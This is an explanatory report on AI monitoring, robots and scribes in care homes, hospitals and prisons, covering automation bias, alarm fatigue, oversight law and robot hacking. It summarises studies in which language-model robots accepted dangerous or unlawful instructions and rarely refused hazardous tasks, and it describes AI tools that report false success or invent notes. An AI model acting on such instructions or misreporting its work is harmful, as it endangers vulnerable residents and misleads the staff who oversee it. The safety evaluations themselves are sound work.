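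Cited sources can also make people more likely to accept a system's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. But they resisted 92% of wrong recommendations when no cited source seemed to support the answer, and only 35% when one did. The physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so the more convincing errors may simply have come with more convincing sources.

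Training is the other usual remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which is more training than most care workers will get. One group could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT, and the other could consult advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The group with the faulty advice scored 73.3% on average, and the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but trained physicians were still misled by the faulty advice.

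People also cannot rely on feeling unsure when they are wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not track the software's accuracy. They tended to be more confident with the software than without it, although this difference was borderline.

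These experiments show that the tendency exists, but not how strong it is on a ward at night. The participants were mostly doctors and students working on recorded or fictional cases, and the researchers planted errors far more often than a decent product would make them. None of the studies measured how often a carer leaves a door closed because her tablet shows no alert. A carer who has known a resident for three years may be harder to mislead than a radiologist looking at an anonymous image. But she is tired, and when the system misses a problem, there is no alert for her to question.

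*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military and attributed overreliance on automation to how people divide their attention. This is a better starting point for a manager than blaming lazy staff. People with too much to watch will stop checking whatever usually turns out to be fine, including a reliable machine.

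### Alarm fatigue

Staff can also trust a machine too little, especially if it often raises alarms that need no action. Alarm fatigue is the loss of responsiveness that follows from too many alarms. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research that found 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, or about 40 an hour. In that research 70.8% of alarms were valid, whereas another study found that only 16.9% correctly signalled a change in the patient or a problem with a machine. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, since an alarm can correctly report a low oxygen reading that needs no action because it recovers within seconds.

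The intensive care study *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that nurses responded ineffectively to about 58% of alarms, meaning that they silenced, ignored or switched off the alarm without investigating it, or came late. After the researchers introduced a manual on alarm management, the share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, which still left more than half of alarms without an effective response. A survey in Makkah, *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, found that nurses on units with frequent false alarms often disabled the alarms and lost confidence in them.

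Someone who has stopped breathing can suffer brain damage within about five minutes, and staff can take longer than that to respond to an alarm. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* describes a test in which 16 nurses cared for simulated patients on a mock 20-bed ward. Their median response time for alarms that needed action was 8.1 minutes, and the slowest response took 63 minutes. They responded faster to alarms that needed no action, with a median of 3.6 minutes, so they were not managing to pick out the important ones. With a smartwatch that helped them sort alarms, the median for alarms needing action fell to 3.3 minutes and the slowest response to 26 minutes.

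#### An invented ward with 20 beds

Bedroom monitors raise far fewer alarms than intensive care equipment, but real emergencies are also much rarer. Suppose a ward has 20 beds, and its monitoring system raises one false alarm per bed per night. One real emergency happens every 30 nights, and the system detects 95% of emergencies. These figures are made up, but the arithmetic works the same way for any ward:

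false alarms in 30 nights = 20 × 30 × 1 = 600

true alarms in 30 nights = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

share of alarms that are real = 0.95 ÷ 600.95 ≈ 0.16%

A nurse who works half the nights would get a real alarm about once every two months, after some 600 false ones. Detecting every real incident would raise the share of real alarms only to 0.17%.

Cutting the false alarms to a tenth would reduce them from 20 a night to two, or 60 in 30 nights. Only about 1.6% of alarms would be real, but if each check takes two minutes, staff would spend four minutes a night on false alarms instead of 40, and it would be realistic to require them to go and look every time.

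Manufacturers can often reduce false alarms by making a system less sensitive, but it then misses more emergencies. Staff may still reach more emergencies in time. Suppose detection on the invented ward falls from 95% to 80%, but staff now answer 90% of alarms in time instead of 60%, because there are far fewer alarms. They would then reach 72% of emergencies in time (0.80 × 0.90), up from 57% (0.95 × 0.60). A detection rate is therefore of little use to a hospital unless the supplier also gives the number of false alarms per bed per night and the hospital measures how quickly its own staff respond.

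### One operator, several robots

A robot that gets stuck or meets something unexpected can signal a remote operator for help. This saves money only if one operator looks after several robots. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each robot needs help four times an hour, for an average of two minutes each time. Six robots would then keep one operator busy for 48 minutes an hour, or 80% of the time.

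That appears to leave some slack, but requests do not arrive one neatly after another. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before help begins is:

average wait = average help time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

This is 2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 8 minutes for six robots and 2 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3 minutes, for three.

| Robots per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait |
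|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 1.3 minutes |
| 4 | 53% | 2.3 minutes |
| 5 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 7 | 93% | 28 minutes |

With eight robots, requests would arrive faster than the operator could deal with them, and the queue would keep growing.

The model assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate. Each takes two minutes on average, but the times vary widely (they follow an exponential distribution). A single operator handles requests in order and never takes a break. The model also assumes that new requests keep coming at the same rate while robots are waiting, which is reasonable if the requests come from residents, who go on needing things. If a stuck robot instead makes no further requests until somebody has helped it, the average wait falls to about 1.8 minutes for six robots and half a minute for three.

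Other assumptions are too optimistic. Several robots often have problems at once, for example when the wireless network fails or a fire alarm closes the corridor doors. If all six stop at the same moment, the last one waits about ten minutes. An eight-minute wait is a nuisance when a robot is delivering towels but unacceptable when it has stopped halfway through lifting a resident. Urgent requests, such as one from a robot that is holding somebody's arm, should therefore go to the front of the queue.

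### Robots that run on language models

The queue model also assumes that a robot detects its own problems and asks for help. That assumption is less safe when a large language model, or a vision-language model that also interprets camera images, plans the robot's actions. An older delivery robot has a short list of tasks, and when it fails it usually stops or bumps into something. A robot with a language model can accept any request a person can put into words. A resident might tell it to take away the walking frame she keeps tripping over, which sounds sensible but could leave her unable to reach the toilet.

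A care robot's errors can also be hard to notice because it reports success. It might say in a friendly sentence that the tablets are in the drawer when they are in the bin, and a busy carer has little reason to check. No one can test every request in advance. The manufacturer can try thousands of sentences, but residents with dementia will use others, and an update to the model may change answers that were safe last month.

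Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested such models for discrimination and safety in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). To test for discrimination, they gave short prompts about a robot's task to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on a local computer. They changed only the description of the person and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer.

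Several results are directly relevant to care homes and prisons. GPT-3.5 chose a sad face for a robot meeting blind, mute or paralysed people, and a happy or surprised one for almost everybody else. It also rated these three groups as less trustworthy partners for a joint task. Mistral chose a sad face for old people. When the prompt described a security patrol, Mistral gave the answer "high risk" a probability of at least 70% for people described as Palestinian, Muslim or Middle Eastern. Both models often gave able-bodied people low priority for rescue, so the bias was not always against disadvantaged groups.

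In a separate safety test, every model accepted some dangerous, violent or unlawful instructions, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids, which would confine anyone who cannot walk unaided.

The study tested only written answers and did not run them on a robot. As the researchers point out, some of its prompts asked the models to judge risk from a person's identity alone, which no sensible designer would do. Current models are far more capable than the two in the discrimination test and probably avoid many of these answers. But the study is still a good template for the tests a buyer should ask to see, with the prompts changed to suit the institution.

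SafeAgentBench, a newer test by Yin, Pang and colleagues (late 2024), comes closer to physical action. It gives AI agents household tasks in a simulated home, many of them hazardous. The most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks described in detail, and changing the language model made little difference. These results are also two years old, so a supplier should provide results for its current model on the robot it is selling, and repeat the tests after each update.

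Azeem and colleagues suggest that if nobody can show a general-purpose system to be safe, it may be better to validate robots for specific, limited conditions of use. In a care home, such a robot could talk about anything but perform only a dozen physical tasks, and it would not touch medicines, walking aids or door locks, whatever anyone asked. A carer could then learn everything the robot is able to do, which would be impossible if it could do almost anything.

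### When the error is in the record

A carer may see a robot take the wrong walking frame, but a mistake in a written record is harder to notice and can last for years. Social workers in Britain increasingly use AI tools that record a conversation, transcribe it and draft the case notes. Research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent institute that studies AI and society, found that 85 local authorities were using these tools (cited in CARE's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

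The institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 authorities in England and Scotland in 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation for social care. The social workers liked the tools. *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (Information for Practice, 2026) reports that the tools saved time on administration and that some social workers said they could build better relationships with people. The interviews are good evidence of what users think, but they do not measure how many errors the tools' notes contain.

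Errors in official records have included false warnings that a person was having suicidal thoughts, according to CARE. Such a mistake could lead a psychiatric ward to watch a patient more closely, and staff might then take her objections as a lack of insight. In Canada, Ontario's auditor general found that most of the AI note-taking tools approved for doctors there produced inaccurate, incomplete or invented notes, according to OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026).

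Omissions are probably harder to catch than inventions. A social worker may be startled to read about suicidal thoughts that nobody mentioned, but nothing in a smooth summary shows her that it left out a woman's trouble with the stairs. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* describes a study in which researchers gave language models real case notes, changing only the person's gender. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in summaries about men. The differences were clearest with Google's Gemma, while Meta's Llama 3 showed none. The choice of model therefore matters, but which one a council uses is often not public. Social workers can't find this bias by checking their own notes, because they never see the version the software would have written about a man.

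Councils rely mainly on the social worker to review each draft. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the report's finding that social workers accept full responsibility for the result, but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are and in what they understand by a "human in the loop". According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, the institute also called councils' evaluation of the tools "limited and light-touch". A social worker with five visits in a day may review all five drafts in the evening, when the drafts have begun to replace her memory of what people told her.

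The person described in the notes could be better at catching errors, because she knows whether she talked about suicide and has only one record to read. A council could send her the notes before they become final and keep the recording until she has had time to object. Keeping it longer reduces her privacy, and someone with dementia may need a relative or advocate to review the notes with her. The council could also compare a few drafts with their recordings each month to see how often the tool makes mistakes.

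### Article 14 on a ward

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act, which does not apply in England, covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that the people in charge must be able to do. Applied to a bedroom monitor that counts as high-risk, they would mean roughly this:

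| Staff must be able to | On a night ward |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot faults | Know that it raises no alarm in the bathroom, or when a patient stops breathing, if that is the case, and see at once when a sensor is off |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Know that a quiet screen does not show that everyone is well |
| Interpret its output correctly | Tell "no movement" from "no reading" |
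| Disregard or override it | Visit a patient whom the system shows as stable, without having to justify it |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Switch it off and have enough staff to take over its checks |

The last requirement is the hardest to meet on a ward. A factory robot is usually in a safe state when it stands still, but a lifting machine that stops with a resident in the air is not. Neither is a monitoring system that somebody has switched off while nurses still rely on it.

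The requirement about automation bias is the weakest. Developers have to enable staff to "remain aware" of it, but the physicians in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also criticises how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the problem between a system's developers and its users. Staff can miss even a clear warning if too few of them are on duty, and the hospital, not the developer, decides staffing levels.

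The hospital also has a duty, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough colleagues to answer an alarm, but neither article specifies how many staff are needed. A hospital with one nurse for 30 patients could therefore argue that it complies because the nurse has a training certificate and can press a stop button.

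Inspectors will therefore have to decide what to accept as proof that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the choice between checklists, which are simple but may not show much, and tests of oversight in practice, which take more resources and depend on the setting. In a simple test on a ward, an inspector could arrive at night, ask for one sensor to be unplugged and time how long staff take to check on the patient.

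The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so there is still time to work this out. The requirements now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses listed in the Act itself, and from August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Robots covered by the EU's machinery rules will be subject to equivalent requirements under those rules, also by August 2028.

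### Measures that work when nobody is watching

Staff have little attention to spare at night, so the most dependable protections are those that still work when everyone is busy. Limits on speed and force are the simplest. A robot moving half as fast hits with a quarter of the energy and has more time to stop. For industrial robots that work beside people, the international specification ISO/TS 15066 gives force and pressure limits for each part of the body, but the underlying pain tests used healthy adults. An 88-year-old with thin skin and brittle bones needs considerably lower limits, and engineers should build them into the hardware so that a software error cannot override them.

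The safe way for a machine to stop depends on its task. A delivery robot that loses its connection can halt at the side of the corridor, clear of the fire exit. A lifting machine should hold the resident steady and let a carer lower her by hand without electricity. A bedroom monitor should alert staff when it has no reading, and if nobody answers an alarm within two minutes, it should alert a second person. Resetting an alarm, as staff did before Morgan-Rose Hart's death, should not count as answering it.

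Each of these measures has a drawback. Slower robots deliver fewer meals, and a monitor that reports every lost reading adds to the alarms that wear staff down. Designers can reduce these alarms by dealing with common causes of lost readings, such as blankets and poor wireless coverage, before the system goes live.

A staffing floor is the minimum number of people who must work each shift, whatever machines the building has. The safest floor is the number who could keep everyone safe with the system switched off. This removes much of the saving that makes such systems attractive, and a home that cannot recruit has a strong reason to object. A home that sets a lower floor should at least have someone on every shift who is free to leave what they are doing, and an agreement with on-call staff who can arrive quickly when the system fails.

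Drills show whether the minimum staffing level is high enough. On one announced night every three months, staff could work with their monitors off and make every check in person, while a manager keeps the system running as a backup where they cannot see it. The manager would record which checks were late and whether new staff knew how to make them. Between drills, the home could trigger an occasional test alarm and time the response, as airports test luggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images. One test a week would add almost nothing to the 140 false alarms on the invented ward. If the night shift cannot finish its rounds during a drill, the home has been relying on the system to make up for a shortage of staff, and the manager should hire more people before buying more sensors.

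## What happens when a machine is hacked, misused or attacked?

Drills prepare staff for a monitoring system that stops by accident, but people can also cause problems on purpose. An outsider might take control of a machine, a member of staff might misuse one that works perfectly, and a resident, prisoner or visitor might hit or break it. Each problem needs its own protection. For example, a firewall won't stop a nurse with a valid password from misusing a system, or a frightened man from throwing a robotic seal across the room.

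### Hospital robots that outsiders could have controlled

TUG is a box-shaped robot that carries medicines, test samples, meals and rubbish around hospitals. In December 2021 Cynerio, a health care security company, found five flaws in the server that controls these robots, according to CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*. During an audit at one hospital, a Cynerio researcher had found a web portal with maps of the building and images from the robots' cameras.

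CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the American government's cybersecurity agency, lists five flaws. The worst scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and could have given an intruder control of the robots. The other four scored between 7.6 and 8.2. These scores reflect how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much of the computer system it would expose, but not what the robot is carrying or who is standing next to it. An intruder could have cancelled deliveries, opened the drawers or kept a lift busy. Delaying a lift could be fatal if a patient needed it to get to surgery, but only a nuisance if a porter needed it to move laundry.

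The manufacturer, Aethon, fixed the flaws in a new version of the software. By 13 April 2022 it had checked every site for active firewalls and updated systems, according to *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from the American health department (HHS). Neither Aethon nor Cynerio found any evidence of an attack. Aethon said its system did not handle sensitive data, but that is hard to reconcile with Cynerio's account of the images, since a camera in a hospital corridor films patients in gowns and on trolleys.

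In March 2021 Bloomberg reported that hackers had gained access to about 150,000 cameras from the American company Verkada, including 330 in an Alabama jail and others in psychiatric hospitals. One video showed staff at a Florida hospital pinning a man to a bed. The hackers broke into Verkada itself, so even a hospital that had protected its own passwords was exposed.

### The Unitree G1

The G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, costs about $20,000. Universities and security researchers can afford it, so more is known about its weaknesses than about those of most humanoids. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reported that the G1 sent data to outside servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator. A longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), added that owners had no setting to turn this off.

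It is less clear what the robot sent. The messages the researchers read contained battery levels, the position and temperature of its joints, and a list of the software it was running. The robot also has cameras and microphones, and the summary of the longer report states that it transmitted sound and images. But the shorter paper states that the researchers' inspection was too limited to confirm this.

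The researchers' figures are also evidence against continuous video. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, or about 2.5 kilobits per second. Video needs several hundred times as much. The reports also give a rate of 1.03 megabits per second, but at that rate the robot would have sent about 77 million bytes in ten minutes. The smaller total does not rule out short recordings, or data sent by another route, such as the separate connection used by the robot's chat function. Mayoral-Vilches also works for a company that sells robot security, and the longer report concludes that customers need the kind of product the company develops. A care home should still want to know why a robot in its lounge contacts a server every five minutes, whatever the messages contain.

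Makris and Finisterre had separately found a flaw that let someone nearby take over several Unitree models. They contacted Unitree in May 2025, but it stopped replying in July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). They published their findings in September, and nine days later Unitree said it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. The flaw affected Unitree's newer robots. Earlier that year, after researchers found a backdoor in an older robot dog, Unitree had said that these newer robots were more secure and did not have that problem, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

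Unitree handled the next case better. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme described another way to take over a G1, which weighs about 41 kg. An intruder could have spied through its cameras and microphones or switched off its collision detection, according to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026). One hijacked G1 could also take over another nearby, although Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room. Unitree paid him a reward and fixed part of the flaw on its own servers before he published. An update on 1 September reportedly fixes the rest, but Laflamme has not checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

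A hacked robot can be physically dangerous. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes a demonstration in which security experts took over a humanoid robot in front of a reporter. The robot stopped responding to its controller, then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

### How common are such flaws?

Security varies widely between manufacturers. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) reviewed 130 publications relevant to remotely operated four-legged robots and scored the security of the leading makes out of 10. Boston Dynamics' Spot got 8.8, ANYbotics' ANYmal 7.2 and Xiaomi's CyberDog 3.8. Unitree's robots and Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, which armed forces use, both got 2.2. The scores are based on public documents and disclosed flaws, so the robots of a company that publishes little might be more or less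 secure than their score suggests. Only 15 of the publications reported direct tests on four-legged robots, and most of the rest covered drones, cars and industrial machines.

In 2017, researchers at the security company IOActive found nearly 50 flaws in robots from several manufacturers, including SoftBank, which makes Pepper (IOActive, 2026). Such flaws are often fixed slowly or not at all. A database that researchers launched in December 2026 lists 255 flaws specific to robots, and only about half have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. Manufacturers may have fixed some of the others without announcing it. But no fix has been reported for three recent flaws in the Vision 60 that could let an intruder watch through the robot's cameras, steer it and lock out its operator.

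The United States has responded by restricting imports. In July 2026 the FCC (2026), which approves radio equipment, stopped authorising new models of foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" unless the Department of War exempts them. The government's reasons included surveillance and the risk that somebody could "remotely commandeer the robots". Institutions can keep using models approved earlier, according to DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026). Manufacturers may supply security updates for these models until at least 1 January 2029 (Security Affairs, *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*).

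A robot's country of origin is a poor guide to its security. The robot from Ghost Robotics, an American company, scored no better than Unitree's. Before buying, a care home or prison would learn more by asking how long the supplier will provide updates, how quickly it fixed the last serious flaw, and whether the robot works without an internet connection.

### Safe fallback in a locked building

It is harder to move people away from a hijacked robot in a prison or locked ward than in a shopping centre, where the manager can ask everyone to leave. Staff have to take people through doors that only staff can open, and they cannot deal with the robot while they do so. Some patients will be asleep or sedated, and a resident with dementia may walk up to the robot out of curiosity.

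Most safety features assume that the machine's software still works well enough to stop it. After a break-in, staff cannot trust the software or the reassuring status on its screen. They need a switch that cuts power to the motors without going through the network or the robot's computer. But cutting the power can create a new danger. Sabouri points out that an emergency stop while a four-legged robot is climbing stairs can make it fall. A safe fallback therefore has to deal with what the machine was doing when it stopped:

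| Machine | Danger if it simply stops | What the fallback must do |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot with medicines | It blocks beds or an escape route, with medicines in reach of residents | Let one person push it aside, keep the drawers locked, and let a nurse open them with a physical key |
| Prison robot with spray | It blocks a gate, or prisoners get at the spray | Close the spray valve whenever power or contact is lost, keep the canister locked in, and let officers move the robot by hand |
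| Lifting machine | A resident is left hanging in a sling | Hold the resident still until carers can lower her by hand |
| Four-legged robot on stairs | It falls on somebody below | Keep it off stairs that people are using, and have it lie down on the next landing if it still can |
| Bedroom monitor | Nobody is checking a patient who needs it | Sound an alarm that does not use the same network, and return staff to checks in person |

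Some of these requirements are harder to meet when a robot is heavy. PROTECT, the Singapore prison robot, is so heavy that officers could move it out of a gateway only if they could release its brakes and its wheels then turned freely. A manufacturer can design the robot to allow this, but the feature is hard to add later. A buyer should ask to see two people move the unpowered robot during the sales demonstration.

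It is also hard to decide who should be able to reach the stop switch. In a care home, anyone should be able to press it, including visitors. In a prison yard, prisoners could use a switch within their reach to disable the robot before a fight, but a man trapped under its wheels needs it to stop at once. One solution is to fit bumpers that cut power to the wheels when anyone touches them, and to give officers a key that disables everything else.

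Robots that can open doors need particular care. A hijacked delivery robot could hold open the exit of a dementia ward, and a resident could walk out into traffic. Staff should be able to cancel a robot's access to doors and lifts without touching the robot. Doing so should not stop the fire alarm from releasing the doors it normally releases.

CISA advises keeping such systems off the open internet and separating them from an organisation's business network. In IEEE Spectrum's report, Mayoral-Vilches gave owners of Unitree robots similar advice and also suggested disabling Bluetooth. In a hospital or care home, the robots and the bedroom monitors should also be on separate networks from each other. Otherwise, staff who disconnect a hijacked robot might also disconnect the monitors in 20 bedrooms. A companion robot whose language model runs on the manufacturer's servers cannot hold a conversation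 without an internet connection, but a home could allow it to reach those servers and nothing else.

Once people are safe, staff should disconnect every robot of the same model, because one flaw usually affects them all. They should save the records before anyone restarts the machine, and tell residents and families if a stranger may have seen or heard them. Who pays for the harm depends partly on whether the supplier had offered an update that the institution did not install.

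### When staff misuse a working system

A member of staff who wants to spy on a resident can use access they already have. Securus, the American prison telephone company, used to sell a mobile phone tracking service that jails could use to locate the people prisoners called. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Cory Hutcheson, a deputy and later sheriff in Missouri, had used it to track people without a warrant, including a judge and state police officers. Users had to upload a legal document, but nobody checked properly, and Hutcheson uploaded papers such as an insurance policy. In 2019 a court sentenced him to six months in prison.

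In care homes, the best-documented misuse involves staff's own phones. In 2015 ProPublica found 35 cases since 2012 in which workers in American nursing homes and assisted living centres had shared photos or videos of residents on social media, including some of residents naked. The count covers only cases that had come to light, and most residents with advanced dementia could not have reported what happened. Installing bedroom cameras or a robot gives such workers a better view of residents, and often a less conspicuous one than holding up a phone.

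Suppliers' employees can misuse remote access too. A technician at the American home security company ADT watched customers through their own cameras more than 9,600 times over about four and a half years. He chose homes where he had noticed attractive women. A technician who maintains cameras in a care home could have the same access to people who are much less likely to notice.

#### Logs, second signatures and outside eyes

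An access log records who opened which camera, when and for how long. ADT's systems held evidence of the technician's viewing, but the company learned of it only after a customer noticed an unfamiliar email address on her account. Somebody therefore has to read the log. If nurses on a psychiatric ward make their night checks by camera, and one nurse opens the same young woman's video 60 times in a night, a manager should ask why. There may be a good reason, such as concern about the patient's pulse. The log should be stored where neither the nurse nor the manager can alter it.

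A two-person rule prevents one employee from completing a sensitive action alone. It suits actions that can wait, such as copying or deleting a recording or giving a technician access to a bedroom. It suits emergencies less well, because waiting for a second officer to approve each use of PROTECT's spray gives a man with a blade more time to attack. The prison could instead let one officer act and have the system immediately send the recording to a reviewer who does not work on that shift. The rule also fails if the two employees are friends or if the second one approves everything without looking. A hospital can test for this by checking how often the second employee refuses a request.

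Reports to someone outside the institution matter most when managers would rather not know about a problem. At Muckamore Abbey, a hospital for people with learning disabilities in Northern Ireland, camera footage from 2017 exposed staff abusing patients and led to prosecutions. The cameras had been recording for months before the hospital officially started using them. Recordings that intrude on patients' privacy can therefore also protect them from violence, provided that the people incriminated by the footage do not control it. An institution could automatically notify an inspector whenever a robot uses force or someone deletes footage of an injury. It could also give prisoners and patients a way to complain without using a monitored telephone line.

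### People who hit or obstruct robots

Staff sometimes mistreat the robots they work beside. *Robots in Organizations* (2008), by Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi, describes how hospital staff responded to a TUG delivery robot. Maternity staff mostly liked it, but on busier medical units, where it blocked corridors and interrupted people, some staff swore at it or kicked it. One nurse who was on the telephone threatened to kick it in the camera if it announced its arrival again. Managers who treated this only as bad behaviour would have missed a useful complaint that the robot got in the way of sick patients.

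Children have different reasons for mistreating robots. Dražen Brščić and colleagues studied a robot in a Japanese shopping centre, where children blocked its path, kicked it and hit it, mainly when several were together with no adult nearby. The researchers programmed it to estimate the risk of abuse and move towards adults, which reduced the abuse. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children who had seriously mistreated the robot. Many were curious about its reactions or enjoyed what they were doing, and about half believed it could perceive the abuse. A robot that cries out when hit might therefore encourage some children to hit it again.

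Evidence from care homes consists mostly of individual incidents. The anthropologist James Wright reported that one resident of the Japanese home he studied repeatedly tried to "skin" Paro, the robotic seal, by pulling off its fur. She may have wanted to see what was inside, or thought it was wearing a coat. A resident who hits a robot may be frightened, in pain or annoyed by the noise. Staff should take the robot away and find out why the resident hit it. They should never restrain a resident just to protect a robot, because restraint can cause injury and the robot can be replaced.

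Prisoners may attack a patrol robot to protest, to create a diversion, or because it has just sprayed a friend. Nobody seems to have published counts of such attacks. Any record of attacks in the Singapore trial should include what the robot was doing in the minutes before.

### Does hitting a robot wrong anyone?

The simplest answer is that attacking a robot wrongs its owner. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that robots are tools that people own, and treating them as persons would divert care and resources from human beings. On this view, kicking a delivery robot is like kicking a vending machine, though it can still be serious if the robot is carrying somebody's heart medicine. A resident who smashes her own robotic cat wrongs nobody, and some people will feel that the view leaves something out.

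One thing it leaves out is the effect on witnesses. Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed 41 people videos of a toy dinosaur robot. The viewers were more physically aroused, and reported more pity and distress, when somebody tormented the robot than when somebody treated it kindly. They knew it was a machine. A resident who believes the robot cat on her lap is alive would probably suffer much more if a visitor threw it at the wall. The visitor would wrong her even if he owned the cat and it felt nothing. This argument depends on someone seeing or hearing about the act, so it does not apply to a technician who takes a broken robot apart in a workshop.

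#### Character

The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that people have no direct duties to animals, but that being cruel to them makes a person hard in dealing with other people. Kate Darling, a researcher on robot ethics, has suggested that a similar argument could justify legal protection for social robots. A carer who gets used to slapping a whimpering robot might find it a little easier to be rough with a distressed resident.

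The philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison between hurting robots and hurting animals. Animals suffer, so somebody who hurts one is practising cruelty, whereas somebody who hits a robot is damaging an object that imitates suffering. There is little evidence that hitting robots makes people more violent. People also seem to distinguish quite sharply between real and imitated suffering. When Christoph Bartneck and colleagues repeated Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim, all 20 participants gave it the strongest shock, although several felt sorry for it. Many of Milgram's volunteers had refused to give a person the strongest shock.

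The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that enjoying violence against a lifelike robot can reveal a vice even if it causes no further harm, because of what the person is imagining and enjoying. This seems right about a carer who torments a robot for fun in front of residents, and a manager would have good reason to watch how he treats the residents. It seems wrong about the nurse who threatened the TUG, because she was angry that it was in her way. A kick alone is therefore weak evidence of anyone's character, and a prison should not punish a prisoner for damaging a robot as though he had assaulted an officer.

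#### Claims of the machine itself

A robot could be wronged in its own right only if it had interests, most obviously if it could suffer. The philosopher John Danaher argues that people can judge this only by behaviour, even in other humans. He concludes that if a robot consistently behaved like a being with moral status, people should treat it as one. An advantage of this view is that people can decide how to act without first solving the problem of consciousness.

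The main objection is that manufacturers design companion robots to imitate signs of feeling. Paro cries and moves when people handle it roughly because its designers connected touch sensors to sounds and motors. A robot with a language model can describe pain fluently because its model learned from text by people who had felt it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch uses the term "gaming problem" for the ability of a system trained on human behaviour to reproduce the usual evidence of sentience without being sentient. The same behaviour is better evidence in humans and animals because nobody built them to produce it.

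This objection weakens the evidence but doesn't prove that no machine can suffer. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would be conscious or have morally significant interests in the near future, and that companies should start assessing them. That concern applies much more to advanced AI models than to a robotic seal, and it has little to do with kicking. If a robot's language model runs on a distant server, the model may never receive any information about a blow to the casing, let alone feel pain from it. It would receive constant verbal abuse, and it would also be affected when the company trains, copies or deletes it.

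The uncertainty gives care homes a modest reason to discourage needless cruelty to talking robots, since asking visitors not to torment one takes almost no effort. It does not justify putting a person at risk for a robot's sake. If a resident hits Emma, the companion robot in Albershausen, with a walking stick, staff should first make sure the resident doesn't fall.

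## Who is answerable when someone is harmed?

A hospital can discipline a nurse who misuses a camera, but many accidents with these machines have no obvious culprit. In an invented case, a care home with 30 residents installs bedroom monitors in January 2027. The software scores each possible fall from 0 to 100 and alerts staff at 60 or above. The manager ends the two-hourly night rounds and cuts the night shift from two carers to one. In March the maker sends out an update that raises the threshold to 75, because many homes had complained about false alarms. A week later Edith, who is 86, slides off her bed at 1.40 a.m. Her fall scores 68, so the carer gets no alert and doesn't find her until 5.30. Edith has a broken hip, and she dies of pneumonia twelve days later.

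| | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Carer | Her tablet was quiet, and she could not visit everyone | The order in which she helped residents |
| Manager | One carer was on duty, and an update had arrived | The rota, the night rounds, any test after an update |
| Owner | What a second night carer would cost | The budget and the contract with the maker |
| Maker | The new threshold missed more slow falls | The threshold, the release notes, the timing of the update |
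| Regulator | What its inspectors saw two years earlier | Inspections and enforcement |
| State | Care homes were short of staff | Public funding and the law on staffing |

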